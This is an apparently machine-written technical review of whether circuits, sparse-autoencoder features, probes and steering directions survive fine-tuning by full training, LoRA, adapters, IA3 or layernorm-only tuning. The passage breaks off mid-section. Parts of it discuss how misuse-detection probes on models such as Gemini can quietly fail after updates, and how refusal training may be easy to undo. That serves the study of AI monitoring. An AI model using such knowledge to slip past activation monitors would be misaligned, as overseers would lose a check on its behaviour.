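# Do interpretability findings survive fine-tuning? Circuits, features and probes under full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and layernorm-only tuning

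## Interpretability findings and the ways a model is adapted

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers who apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, look for the parts of a model that carry out a task, for the concepts that its internal numbers encode, or for a signal that gives away some property of the text, such as harmful intent. They usually do this work on one fixed set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training (also called parameters). Developers, though, rarely leave the weights alone. They take a base model, often one trained only to predict text, and train it further so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or does some particular job well. This further training is fine-tuning, and its product is an adapted model, with different weights.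 An explanation that researchers found in the base model may or may not hold in the adapted one. ("Base model" here means the model before the adaptation in question, even if that model had already gone through some earlier fine-tuning.)

A company that runs a chatbot may want to catch people who use it to break into computers. It could have a second language model check every conversation, but that is expensive. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes the chatbot's internal numbers as its input, is cheaper. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. At the company Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a somewhat more elaborate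 probe for the company's model Beam. With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set (data kept aside for such settings), it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data, against 72.7% for a language model that checked the text. The probe has roughly 350,000 parameters, all trained only on Beam's internal numbers.

When the company fine-tunes its chatbot and ships the successor, it has to decide whether to keep the old probe. The published evidence is mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that probes trained on base models kept similar accuracy on those models' successors in four model families. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that fine-tuning often made such probes markedly worse. Explaining how both can be true requires knowing what a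 probe is attached to and how fine-tuning can change it.

### What researchers find inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. That vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it only by adding something to it. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens in the text. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks that work on one token at a time) transform what is already there. The running sum is called the residual stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

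$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token starts with and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ add. The formula leaves out the normalization layers, which rescale the vector to a standard size before a component receives it and then multiply and shift its entries by learned amounts.

The numbers at any point in this computation are activations. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can examine what one head contributed to it. All components take their input from this shared stream, so fine-tuning the weights of layer 3 changes the input to every later layer, including layers whose own weights stayed fixed.

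A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers identify as performing a given task. In the standard small example, the task is to continue a repeated sequence. Many models predict C after A B C A B, and in a two-layer model two kinds of attention head produce this prediction together. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. At the second B, an induction head attends to that position and raises the probability of C.

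The crudest way to check such an explanation is ablation, which means overwriting a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over many texts, and checking whether the model does worse on the task. But activations carry many kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Besides the landmark, the activations encode that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location, and ablation may damage any of this information. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activations with the saved values. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about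 which landmark is meant.

Patching works in two directions. In noising, researchers put activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt to find which components the behaviour depends on. In denoising, they put clean activations into the corrupted run to find which components are enough to restore the behaviour. To test a whole circuit, they patch everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit alone reproduces. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour, so a score of 75% in an adapted model is hard to interpret without the circuit's score in the base model.

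Circuits are usually made of heads and MLP layers, which are hard to put a name to. Single neurons are not much better, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space, and the main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries:

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$$

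Each entry is a feature with a direction $d_i$ and a strength $z_i$, which is zero on most inputs. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty keeps the list of active features short. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sorts features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, into groups such as refusal phrasing, markdown formatting and programming constructs.

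Researchers judge a dictionary partly by its reconstruction error. Even a small error can destroy something the model needs, so they also put the reconstruction back into the running model and measure how well it predicts text. Suppose the model's loss (its prediction error) is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when they blank out the activation, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction in place. The dictionary has then recovered 7.6 points of the 8.0-point increase, or 95%. Researchers cannot tell from either number whether the label on a feature is right. To test that, they have to strengthen or suppress the feature and watch the output.

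The simplest probe is a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers measure its accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between their training, validation and test sets. They used very long prompts only in the test set, and probes trained on short prompts did badly on them. Held-out tests like these change only the inputs, so a good result is no evidence that the probe will still work on the same inputs after fine-tuning changes the model.

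Accuracy at one threshold depends on both how well the probe separates the classes and where the threshold is set, so much of the literature reports AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that later layers use it.

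A steering direction, or steering vector, is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites the best-known case, a "refusal direction" in chat models that is causally important for their refusals of harmful requests. Researchers test a steering direction by measuring how the model's behaviour changes and checking for side effects. A direction that steers refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal, so fine-tuning could leave the direction in place and change something else that also causes refusals.

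### Four methods, and four things that differ between fine-tunes

Full fine-tuning trains every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds a trained matrix of small rank to each weight matrix it adapts, so the change to each matrix has only a few independent directions. An adapter is a small trained network inserted into the layers of a frozen model. (Many people also call a set of LoRA weights an adapter, but here the word means only the inserted network.) Layernorm-only tuning trains only the scale and shift parameters of the normalization layers.

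It is tempting to line up a LoRA model beside a fully fine-tuned one and credit any difference between them to LoRA. But the name of the method settles only which parameters may move. The training objective can differ as well: one developer has the model imitate sample answers, another rewards it for answers that people prefer. So can the data. Duan applied LoRA of the same rank to the same models with different training sets, and probes for harmful requests held up well after training on privacy rewriting but degraded after training on safety data. The permitted parameters were the same each time. (All of Duan's fine-tunes used LoRA or a variant of it on a compressed model, so no comparison with full fine-tuning follows from them.)

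How far training moves a model depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as much as on the method. A long LoRA run at a high learning rate can move a model further than a short run of full fine-tuning at a low one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, separated the effect of distance from that of data in one experiment by fine-tuning a single model on three collections of text at three doses. At equal dose, safety-oriented training changed a frozen probe's error rates more than general training did. Elsewhere in the study, the probe's false alarm rate at least doubled or halved in 8 of 9 comparisons in one phase and in 3 of 9 in another. The phases differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the gap to the kind of update. This problem is present but unacknowledged in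 many comparisons between adaptation methods.

Distance can also be measured in several ways, such as by the change in the weights, the outputs or the activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports the cosine similarity of activations before and after training (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) and finds that it stays high even after substantial fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that an old explanation still holds, because cosine similarity can stay high when a small but important component changes. For example, suppose an activation has a component of 10 that every input shares and a component of 1 that marks a harmful request. If fine-tuning deletes the second component, the cosine similarity is still 0.995. If it flips that component's sign, so that a probe for it would be exactly wrong, the similarity is 0.98.

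A fair comparison of adaptation methods would therefore use the same objective and data for each method, and either match the distance or report results at several distances.

### Reuse and rediscovery

There are two ways to test whether a finding has survived. The reuse test applies the base model's circuit, dictionary or probe to the adapted model unchanged, keeping the probe's threshold fixed. The rediscovery test runs the original interpretability method again on the adapted model and compares the new result with the original. Either test can pass while the other fails, so neither is a stricter version of the other.

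A hypothetical model has components A, B and C, and only C feeds the output. In the base model, A finds the answer, C passes it on, and B does something unrelated. A researcher who adds noise to one component at a time finds that the model fails the task when A or C is noised, and so reports a circuit of A and C. After fine-tuning, B also finds the answer, and C can pass it on if either A or B supplies it.

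For the reuse test, the researcher keeps A and C and noises everything else, including B. The model still answers correctly, so the old circuit passes with full marks. For the rediscovery test, the researcher repeats the one-at-a-time search. Noising A now does no harm, because B supplies the answer, and noising B does no harm because of A. The search returns C alone, half of the old circuit. (A search by denoising would have returned all three, which is also a mismatch, though a different one.)

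Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate, and real models contain something like it. Some attention heads contribute little to a task until another head fails, then partly compensate for it. The compensation is usually incomplete, making up about 70% of the lost effect in one study they cite, so a search still tends to find the original component, but with a smaller measured effect.

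In the opposite case, the old probe stops working even though the direction it reads survives fine-tuning. Suppose a probe scores harmless prompts 0 and harmful ones 1, with a threshold at 0.5. If fine-tuning adds 0.6 to every score, harmless prompts score 0.6 and harmful ones 1.6, so the old probe flags every prompt as harmful. A new probe trained on the adapted model finds the same direction, sets its threshold at 1.1 and classifies every prompt correctly.

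In the worst of 18 comparisons by Shire and Kim, a probe set to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 15.12% of them after an update. AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks prompts, changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons, so checking it alone would have missed the problem. Duan found that the ranking itself could also get worse, but probes retrained on the adapted models recovered a median of 98% of the loss, because the information was still there and only the old probe was misaligned with it.

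Whether that last result counts as a successful rediscovery depends on whether one compares the probes' accuracy or their directions. The retrained probes match the old ones in accuracy, which supports the claim that the model still encodes the property in a linearly readable form, but not that the property still lies along the old direction. A rediscovery test also needs a baseline for disagreement, because two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds do not learn identical sets of features. A base dictionary and an adapted one would therefore disagree somewhat even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

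The engineer with the old probe needs the reuse test, run at the threshold the probe will use in practice. A researcher who wants to know whether the adapted model still solves a task the same way also needs rediscovery, because a circuit can keep working after the model has stopped depending on it.

### The expectation of shallow edits

At the start of 2025, researchers commonly expected most findings to survive fine-tuning. Reviewing the work to that point, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that existing fine-tuning methods "primarily make shallow edits to existing model representations and circuitry". They relied on three studies, led by Jain, Prakash and Lee. Prakash's group had found that fine-tuning improves a capability mainly by strengthening circuits already in the base model, with little sign of fundamentally new mechanisms. The other two had found that fine-tuning can hide a capability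 that simple changes to the model then restore. Sharkey and colleagues therefore warned that training a model to refuse harmful requests may be easy to undo.

If the expectation is right, an old circuit should stay faithful in the adapted model, and a fresh search should return mostly the same components. The expectation implies less about probes, since an edit that is shallow by any reasonable definition can still push thousands of harmless prompts over a probe's threshold. Behaviour can also change even if the expectation holds. A model whose dangerous capability is merely hidden acts quite differently from its base model, although the circuit for that capability is intact.

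The summary also covers all fine-tuning together, without separate conclusions for LoRA, adapters or layernorm-only tuning. The following sections examine whether the summary holds for each kind of finding, starting with what each tuning method can change.

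## What each adaptation method can change inside a transformer

Fine-tuning is expected to make shallow edits in most cases, but the changes it can make depend on which parameters are trainable. Much of this follows from each method's formulas alone.

The query, key and value matrices of an attention layer and the input matrix of an MLP read from the residual stream, meaning they take their input from it. The output matrices of the attention layer and the MLP write to the stream, meaning the model adds their output to it. The counts below assume a 4096 × 4096 matrix, which is typical of a model with 7 billion parameters.

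| Method | What it computes | Numbers trained | What stays exactly as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | $W + \Delta W$ | 16,777,216 per matrix | Nothing |
| LoRA, rank 8 | $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ | 65,536 per matrix | $W$ itself, and all parameters outside the chosen matrices |
| Inserted adapter, inner width 8 | $h + f_2(\tanh f_1(h))$ | 69,640 per adapter | All old weight matrices |
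| IA3 | $l \odot h$ | 4,096 per rescaled vector | All old parameters |
| Layernorm-only tuning | $g \odot \hat{x} + b$ | 8,192 per normalization layer | All weight matrices |

### Full fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, $\Delta W$ can be any matrix, and training also updates the embeddings, the output head and the normalization layers. The method has no constraint that preserves circuits, features or probes, so any that survive do so because training happened not to disrupt them.

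In practice it leaves a lot alone. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared public base models with their instruction-tuned and reasoning versions, using the singular value decomposition. This writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. Pieces with large singular values have the most effect on the matrix's output. He and Cao found that post-training multiplied nearly all the singular values by the same factor, about 0.9 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B and almost exactly 1 in an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The attention output matrices of reasoning models were an exception, with a factor of about 1.4. When they replaced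 the tuned Qwen model's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by 0.9, its score on grade-school mathematics problems went from 95.75% to 95.25%.

They also found that the input directions $v_i$ and the output directions $u_i$ of each matrix had rotated by nearly the same rotation, and they conclude that the shared rotation encodes what the model learned in post-training. That conclusion seems too strong. If several pieces have the same singular value, one can rotate their $u$'s and $v$'s together and get back exactly the same matrix:

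$$(UQ)(\sigma I)(VQ)^\top = \sigma UV^\top$$

If the singular values are close but not equal, the matrix barely changes, so a shared rotation can be a sign that training hardly touched it. He and Cao tested the rotation by restoring the base model's output directions while leaving the input directions rotated, and accuracy fell to zero on every benchmark. But mismatching the two sides would wreck the matrix whether or not training had changed it much. The safer conclusion is that these models kept the base model's pairing of inputs with outputs, although full fine-tuning could have replaced it.

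### LoRA: a few directions per matrix

LoRA replaces the unrestricted $\Delta W$ with a product of two thin matrices. In the notation of Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, the adapted layer computes

$$Y = \left(W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)X$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen $m \times n$ matrix, $B$ is $m \times r$, $A$ is $r \times n$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the update. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the base model. The trained parameters number $r(m+n)$. At rank 8 that is $8 \times 8192 = 65{,}536$, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

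The restriction is easiest to see at rank 1, where $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a^\top$. For an input $x$ the update contributes

$$\alpha\, b\,(a^\top x) = \alpha\,(a \cdot x)\, b$$

The bracketed term, $a \cdot x$, is a number. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, its update always adds a multiple of $b$ to the stream, and the input determines only which multiple. At rank 8 there are eight such directions. If the matrix reads from the stream, its update depends on the input only through $a \cdot x$, so any part of the input perpendicular to $a$ has no effect on the update.

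This rank-1 update directly shifts the score of a probe with weights $w$ on the stream by $\alpha (a \cdot x)(w \cdot b)$. Two random directions in 4096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, so an update unrelated to the probe's property should barely move the score. But an update trained on safety data may well be related to that property. The estimate for the direct effect also covers only one matrix. A rank-8 LoRA run that adapts both writing matrices in each of 32 layers can write along 512 directions. Later frozen layers can then respond to the changed stream along any of their own directions, so a low-rank weight update can produce a change in the activations that is not low-rank.

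LoRA also follows a different path from full fine-tuning from the very first step. Write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues derive the first updates under plain gradient descent:

$$\Delta W_{\text{full}} = -\eta\, G X^\top \qquad \Delta W_{\text{LoRA}} = -\eta \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G X^\top A_0^\top A_0$$

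The extra factor $A_0^\top A_0$ keeps only the part of the input that lies in $r$ random directions, so the same data and learning rate give different updates.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for this difference in finished models. They took the ten output directions with the largest singular values in each fine-tuned matrix and counted a direction as an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every output direction $u_i$ of the original matrix was below a threshold. LoRA produced many intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256, and in the smaller model RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. There were almost none in fully fine-tuned models or in a LoRA model with rank 2048, whose update is hardly low-rank.

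An intruder dimension is new in that the matrix now sends a lot of its output along a direction that was not prominent in its output before. Despite the name, the base model may still have been able to express that direction. The old output directions of a square matrix span the whole space, so any new direction is a mixture of them. In 4096 dimensions, an even mixture of all of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

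To find out what intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled the strongest one in each matrix by a factor $\lambda$:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing and $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder. They then measured accuracy on the fine-tuning task, and measured forgetting as the increase in the model's loss on text like its original training data. In LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics with rank 256, $\lambda = 0.3$ reduced forgetting by a third and test accuracy by 0.1%. As a control, they scaled down neighbouring directions inherited from the base model, and forgetting increased. This is good causal evidence that intruders damage old abilities. It is weaker evidence that the new task doesn't need them, because at rank 16 the same intervention reduced accuracy by 15%.

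In most of the paper's comparisons, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, even where both methods reached the same accuracy. Full fine-tuning evidently forgets by means other than intruder dimensions. LoRA forgot more at high learning rates, and also when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row, where each task added its own intruder dimensions.

The number of intruders depends heavily on the model and the settings. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated how strong an update must be before an intruder appears, using only the singular values of the base matrix. Their formula is

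$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the critical strength for that matrix, $\gamma$ is LoRA's scaling factor $\alpha/r$, and $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the largest singular value of the update. If $s^*$ is 2, one would have to double the finished update to create an intruder, and if it is below 1 the formula predicts one already. The prediction landed within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices. That sounds better than it is, since guessing the median threshold for every matrix in a LoRA run does equally well (though one has to measure the thresholds first). More impressively, the formula separated matrices with intruders from matrices without them at an average AUC of 0.89.

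With the same LoRA recipe at rank 256, intruder dimensions appeared in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B, 8 to 17% of those in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none of those in OLMo-2-7B. Halving the learning rate for Mistral reduced its share to 27% and cut forgetting by about three quarters, without reducing performance on mathematics problems. So a finding that failed under LoRA in Mistral might have held in OLMo-2, or in Mistral with a lower learning rate.

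Xie and Alanwar also explain why full fine-tuning avoids intruders. Its updates to the Qwen and Llama models spread over roughly 350 to 385 directions per matrix, and the strongest direction reached less than 1% of the critical strength. To separate the effect of an update's shape from that of its size, they built artificial updates of equal size. An update concentrated in one randomly placed direction created intruders in every matrix they tried. An update aligned with the base matrix's strongest directions created none at any strength. A related count in *VeFA* (2025), for LoRA on six language-understanding tasks, suggests that the number of intruders in a layer doesn't reliably show how much of the update they carry, since a few can carry much of it and many can carry little.

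None of this work tested a circuit, a dictionary or a probe. But an intruder dimension in a matrix that writes to the residual stream means the model now adds a lot along a direction that was not prominent when researchers trained the base model's dictionary. The dictionary's reconstruction would probably get worse along that direction first.

### Seven times less movement

The smaller size of LoRA updates is better known than their shape. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured how far weights moved when models learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which training rewards correct answers instead of supplying them. The change relative to the size of the original weights was about seven times smaller under LoRA:

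| Part of the model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 0.000146 | 0.001063 |
| Attention layers | 0.000168 | 0.001140 |
| Output head | 0 | 0.000456 |
| Embeddings | 0 | 0.000263 |
| Normalization layers | 0 | 0.000005 |

The zeros are exact because LoRA had no access to those parts in this set-up. The factor of seven is much less certain. The LoRA run used a compressed 32-billion-parameter model at training step 100, while the full run used an uncompressed 14-billion-parameter model at step 200. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Xie and Alanwar used the same data and number of steps for both methods, and they describe the total size of the two kinds of update as comparable.

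Verma also reports that the fully fine-tuned 14B model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.458 to 0.222 when it reasoned at length before answering, while a 14B model tuned with LoRA scored 0.467. Verma attributes the drop to changes in the embeddings and the output head. This explanation is plausible but untested. Fine-tuning everything except those two parts would show whether it is correct.

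### Inserted adapters and IA3

An inserted adapter squeezes an activation $h$ of width $d$ down to a smaller width $m$, applies a non-linear function, expands the result back to width $d$ and adds it to $h$. He, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation*, give the standard form:

$$h' = f_2(\tanh f_1(h)) + h$$

With $d = 4096$ and $m = 8$, the two projections have 65,536 weights, the same number as LoRA at rank 8, plus 4,104 bias terms. As with LoRA, one adapter can change the activation along only a limited number of directions, because the output of $f_2$ lies in an $m$-dimensional space apart from a constant offset. Unlike LoRA, an adapter has a non-linear step between its projections, so it can't be merged into the original weights after training.

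Adapters complicate circuit analysis in a way the other methods do not, because they add components with no counterpart in the base model. A researcher who reuses a circuit from the base model and patches everything outside it must decide whether to patch the adapters too, and the faithfulness score may depend on that choice.

IA3 is more restrictive still. It multiplies the entries of certain activations by learned numbers: the keys and values in attention, and the activations in the middle of each MLP. Rescaling the output of a matrix $W$ by a vector $l$ amounts to replacing $W$ with $\mathrm{diag}(l)\,W$, where $\mathrm{diag}(l)$ is the matrix with $l$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each neuron in the MLP keeps the direction along which it writes to the stream, and only its volume changes. An explanation of the form "this neuron adds that direction" should therefore stay true, although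 the neuron may come to matter much more or much less. (*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits under IA3 as well as LoRA.)

### How far the activations move

He et al. measured whether inserted adapters disturb a model's activations less than full fine-tuning does. They passed the same 5,000 tokens through BERT-base before and after each kind of tuning. For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of token representations, then correlated these similarities with those from the untuned model. At every layer, the adapter-tuned model stayed closer to the original than the fully fine-tuned model did. In both cases, most of the change was in the top layers.

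The comparison has two flaws. The adapter runs used a learning rate five times higher, so the methods differed in more than what they trained. The adapter runs also trained the normalization layers, as is common practice, so they combine two of the methods in the table above.

More recent studies mostly use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which also compares the arrangement of activations in two models and equals 1 when the arrangements match. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a CKA above 0.93 between base and LoRA-tuned activations at every layer and rank it examined. It also compared the base activations with the change LoRA made to them. The similarity was about 0.3 in early layers, 0.05 to 0.08 at layer 18, and above 0.55 in late layers, so the change resembled the base activations least in the middle of the model. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained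 Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026), full fine-tuning moved the activations of layers 9 to 11 considerably further than LoRA did, while both methods left layer 0 nearly unchanged.

Findings about early layers may not be safe from fine-tuning. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning changed the performance of probes mostly in later layers, which gives some support for trusting early-layer findings, but the changes in attention patterns varied with the task and the model. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on compressed models of protein sequences and found that the depth at which the two methods diverged depended on the pretrained model.

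A more basic problem is that rotating every activation in a layer by the same rotation would leave the similarities between tokens unchanged, so both measures would give a perfect match. An old probe, whose weights did not rotate, could still fail completely. High similarity shows that a new probe could probably find the same information, which is a rediscovery result, but it provides little evidence about whether the old probe can be reused.

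### What layernorm-only tuning can change

Layernorm-only tuning usually trains the fewest parameters of any method here, and yet it is not a gentler version of LoRA. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the input, and $g$ and $b$ for the trained scale (the gain) and shift (the bias), a normalization layer computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \hat{x} + b, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

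The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Let $W$ be a matrix that reads this normalized activation. Its output is

$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) = W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,\hat{x} + Wb$$

Layernorm-only tuning thus leaves $W$ fixed and changes the scale and offset of its input. If training moves the gain from $g$ to $g'$ and the bias from $b$ to $b'$, this is equivalent to adding $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g' - g)$ to the effective matrix and $W(b' - b)$ to the constant. If $W$ has full rank and every gain changes, the added matrix also has full rank. Tuning 4,096 gains can therefore produce a change of rank 4096, whereas a rank-8 LoRA update uses 65,536 parameters.

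The change to $W$ can have full rank, but it can only rescale each column or flip its sign. The query, key and value matrices also share one gain vector, so training cannot make the queries more sensitive to one entry of the stream without doing the same for the keys and values. Many recent models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that drops the mean subtraction and the bias, leaving only the rescaling.

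In most current models, the normalization layers sit where components read from the residual stream, so tuning them leaves the writing matrices unchanged, and each MLP neuron keeps its output direction, as under IA3. BERT instead normalizes the stream itself after each component adds its output, and Gemma 2 normalizes each component's output as well as its input. In those models, the gains also alter how components write to the stream.

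One would expect circuits to keep the same components but with different connections between them. If one component writes along $u$ and another reads with weights $w$, the strength of their connection is $\sum_j w_j g_j u_j$, ignoring the division by $\sigma$. For example, if $w = (1, 1)$, $u = (1, -0.9)$ and both gains are 1, the strength is 0.1. Raising the second gain by 20% changes it to $1 - 1.08 = -0.08$, which reverses the connection's sign. This can happen wherever large terms nearly cancel.

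The prediction for features is weaker. Fixed output directions suggest that a dictionary trained on the residual stream should still apply, with features firing at different strengths. But an MLP in a model of this size has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output directions can together span the whole space. The dictionary may reconstruct new mixtures of these directions badly.

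Tuning should be more likely to invalidate a residual-stream probe's threshold than its direction, because components still write along the same directions but in different amounts. For a probe on normalized activations, tuning the normalization layer just before it directly distorts the input. An engineer can correct this distortion without new data by multiplying each probe weight $w_j$ by $g_j/g'_j$ and adjusting the threshold for the new bias. This does not remove the effects of earlier tuned layers.

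### Changing the parameters without changing the function

The same formula yields a warning for anyone who compares weights. Choose any vector $c$ without zeros, multiply the gain and the bias by it, and divide it out again in every matrix that reads the result:

$$\tilde g = c \odot g, \qquad \tilde b = c \odot b, \qquad \tilde W = W\,\mathrm{diag}(1/c)$$

Then $\tilde W\,\mathrm{diag}(\tilde g) = W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ and $\tilde W \tilde b = Wb$, so the model computes the same function as before. For example, if every entry of $c$ is 2, the gains double and the reading matrices halve, which moves the weights far from their original values without changing any output.

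The normalized activations have also doubled. A probe that takes them as input and keeps its old threshold may give wrong answers, even though the model behaves identically on every input. A probe on the residual stream is unaffected. A failed reuse test therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning changed the computation. For weight comparisons, multiplying the gain into the matrix first and comparing $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ between models avoids this problem.

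This also complicates the evidence on what ordinary fine-tuning does to normalization layers. He and Cao found that the gain vectors of post-trained models almost always had a cosine similarity of 1 with those of the base model, and Verma's full fine-tune changed the gains by a relative 0.000005. Full fine-tuning apparently changes the gains very little, but it can get the same effect by rescaling the columns of $W$ directly. Nearly unchanged gains therefore do not show that components read the stream with the same sensitivities as before. The results do suggest that layernorm-only tuning forces a model to adapt through parameters that full fine-tuning would hardly change.

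### The evidence on layernorm-only tuning

Training these parameters alone works surprisingly well. Qi, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained only the layernorm gains and biases of BERT and GPT-2, about 0.03 to 0.04% of the parameters. On eight language-understanding tasks, BERT-large averaged 76.1 with this method, compared with 74.8 for training all of the model's bias terms, 78.2 for adapters with ten times as many trained parameters, and 79.9 for full fine-tuning. On text generation with GPT-2, the gap to full fine-tuning was small.

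*Tuning LayerNorm in Attention* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2023) used layernorm tuning to teach language models to work with images. Its main version also trains the embeddings, the output head and the connector that feeds in the image, so it is not strictly layernorm-only. It trains 3.78% of the parameters at the 7B size. A stricter version trains 0.004%, which matches the 266,240 gains in a 7B Llama model (65 normalization layers with 4,096 gains each). The stricter version beat full fine-tuning on image captioning with some models but clearly lost on a broader test of perception and reasoning.

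Zhao and colleagues also measured the similarity between different layers of the same model. It was on average 10.6% lower after layernorm tuning than after full fine-tuning (0.585 against 0.624 in the model built on Vicuna-7B, for example), and they take lower values as a sign of greater expressive power. Similarity between layers does not measure how far either model moved from its base, so it cannot show whether layernorm-only tuning preserves or disrupts old representations. Neither study reports another measurement that might seem relevant to interpretability.

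Nobody appears to have published a circuit-level study of layernorm-only tuning in a language model. The nearest interpretability work, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) and its larger successor *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), uses fine-tuning to remove the normalization layers instead of tuning them. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) does tune these layers, but in image classifiers, and leaves language models to future work. The predictions above about circuits, features and probes are therefore untested derivations. Testing the one about circuits would take little compute. An experiment could train only the layernorm gains of a model with a known circuit, using the same task, and check whether the circuit's components stay while their connections change.

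## Whether circuits survive fine-tuning

The best-designed test of whether a circuit survives fine-tuning is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which is also one of the oldest. The paper locates a circuit in Llama-7B and then looks for it in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. Two of these were trained on the same data, one with LoRA and the other with full fine-tuning. Llama-7B is now several generations old, but few later studies have such a matched pair.

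In the entity-tracking task, the model reads that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on for seven boxes, then completes "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. Llama-7B gets 66% right, and Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot, gets 67%. Goat-7B (LoRA) and FLoat-7B (full fine-tuning) both get 82%, although they were fine-tuned only on arithmetic.

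### Finding the circuit

Ordinary activation patching overwrites a head's output for every later component at once. Path patching overwrites it along one route only. One chosen component downstream receives the value from the corrupted prompt while all the others still receive the original, so researchers learn which heads feed which. If $p_{\text{org}}$ is the probability of the right answer before the intervention and $p_{\text{patch}}$ the probability after it, the score of a route is

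$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}}$$

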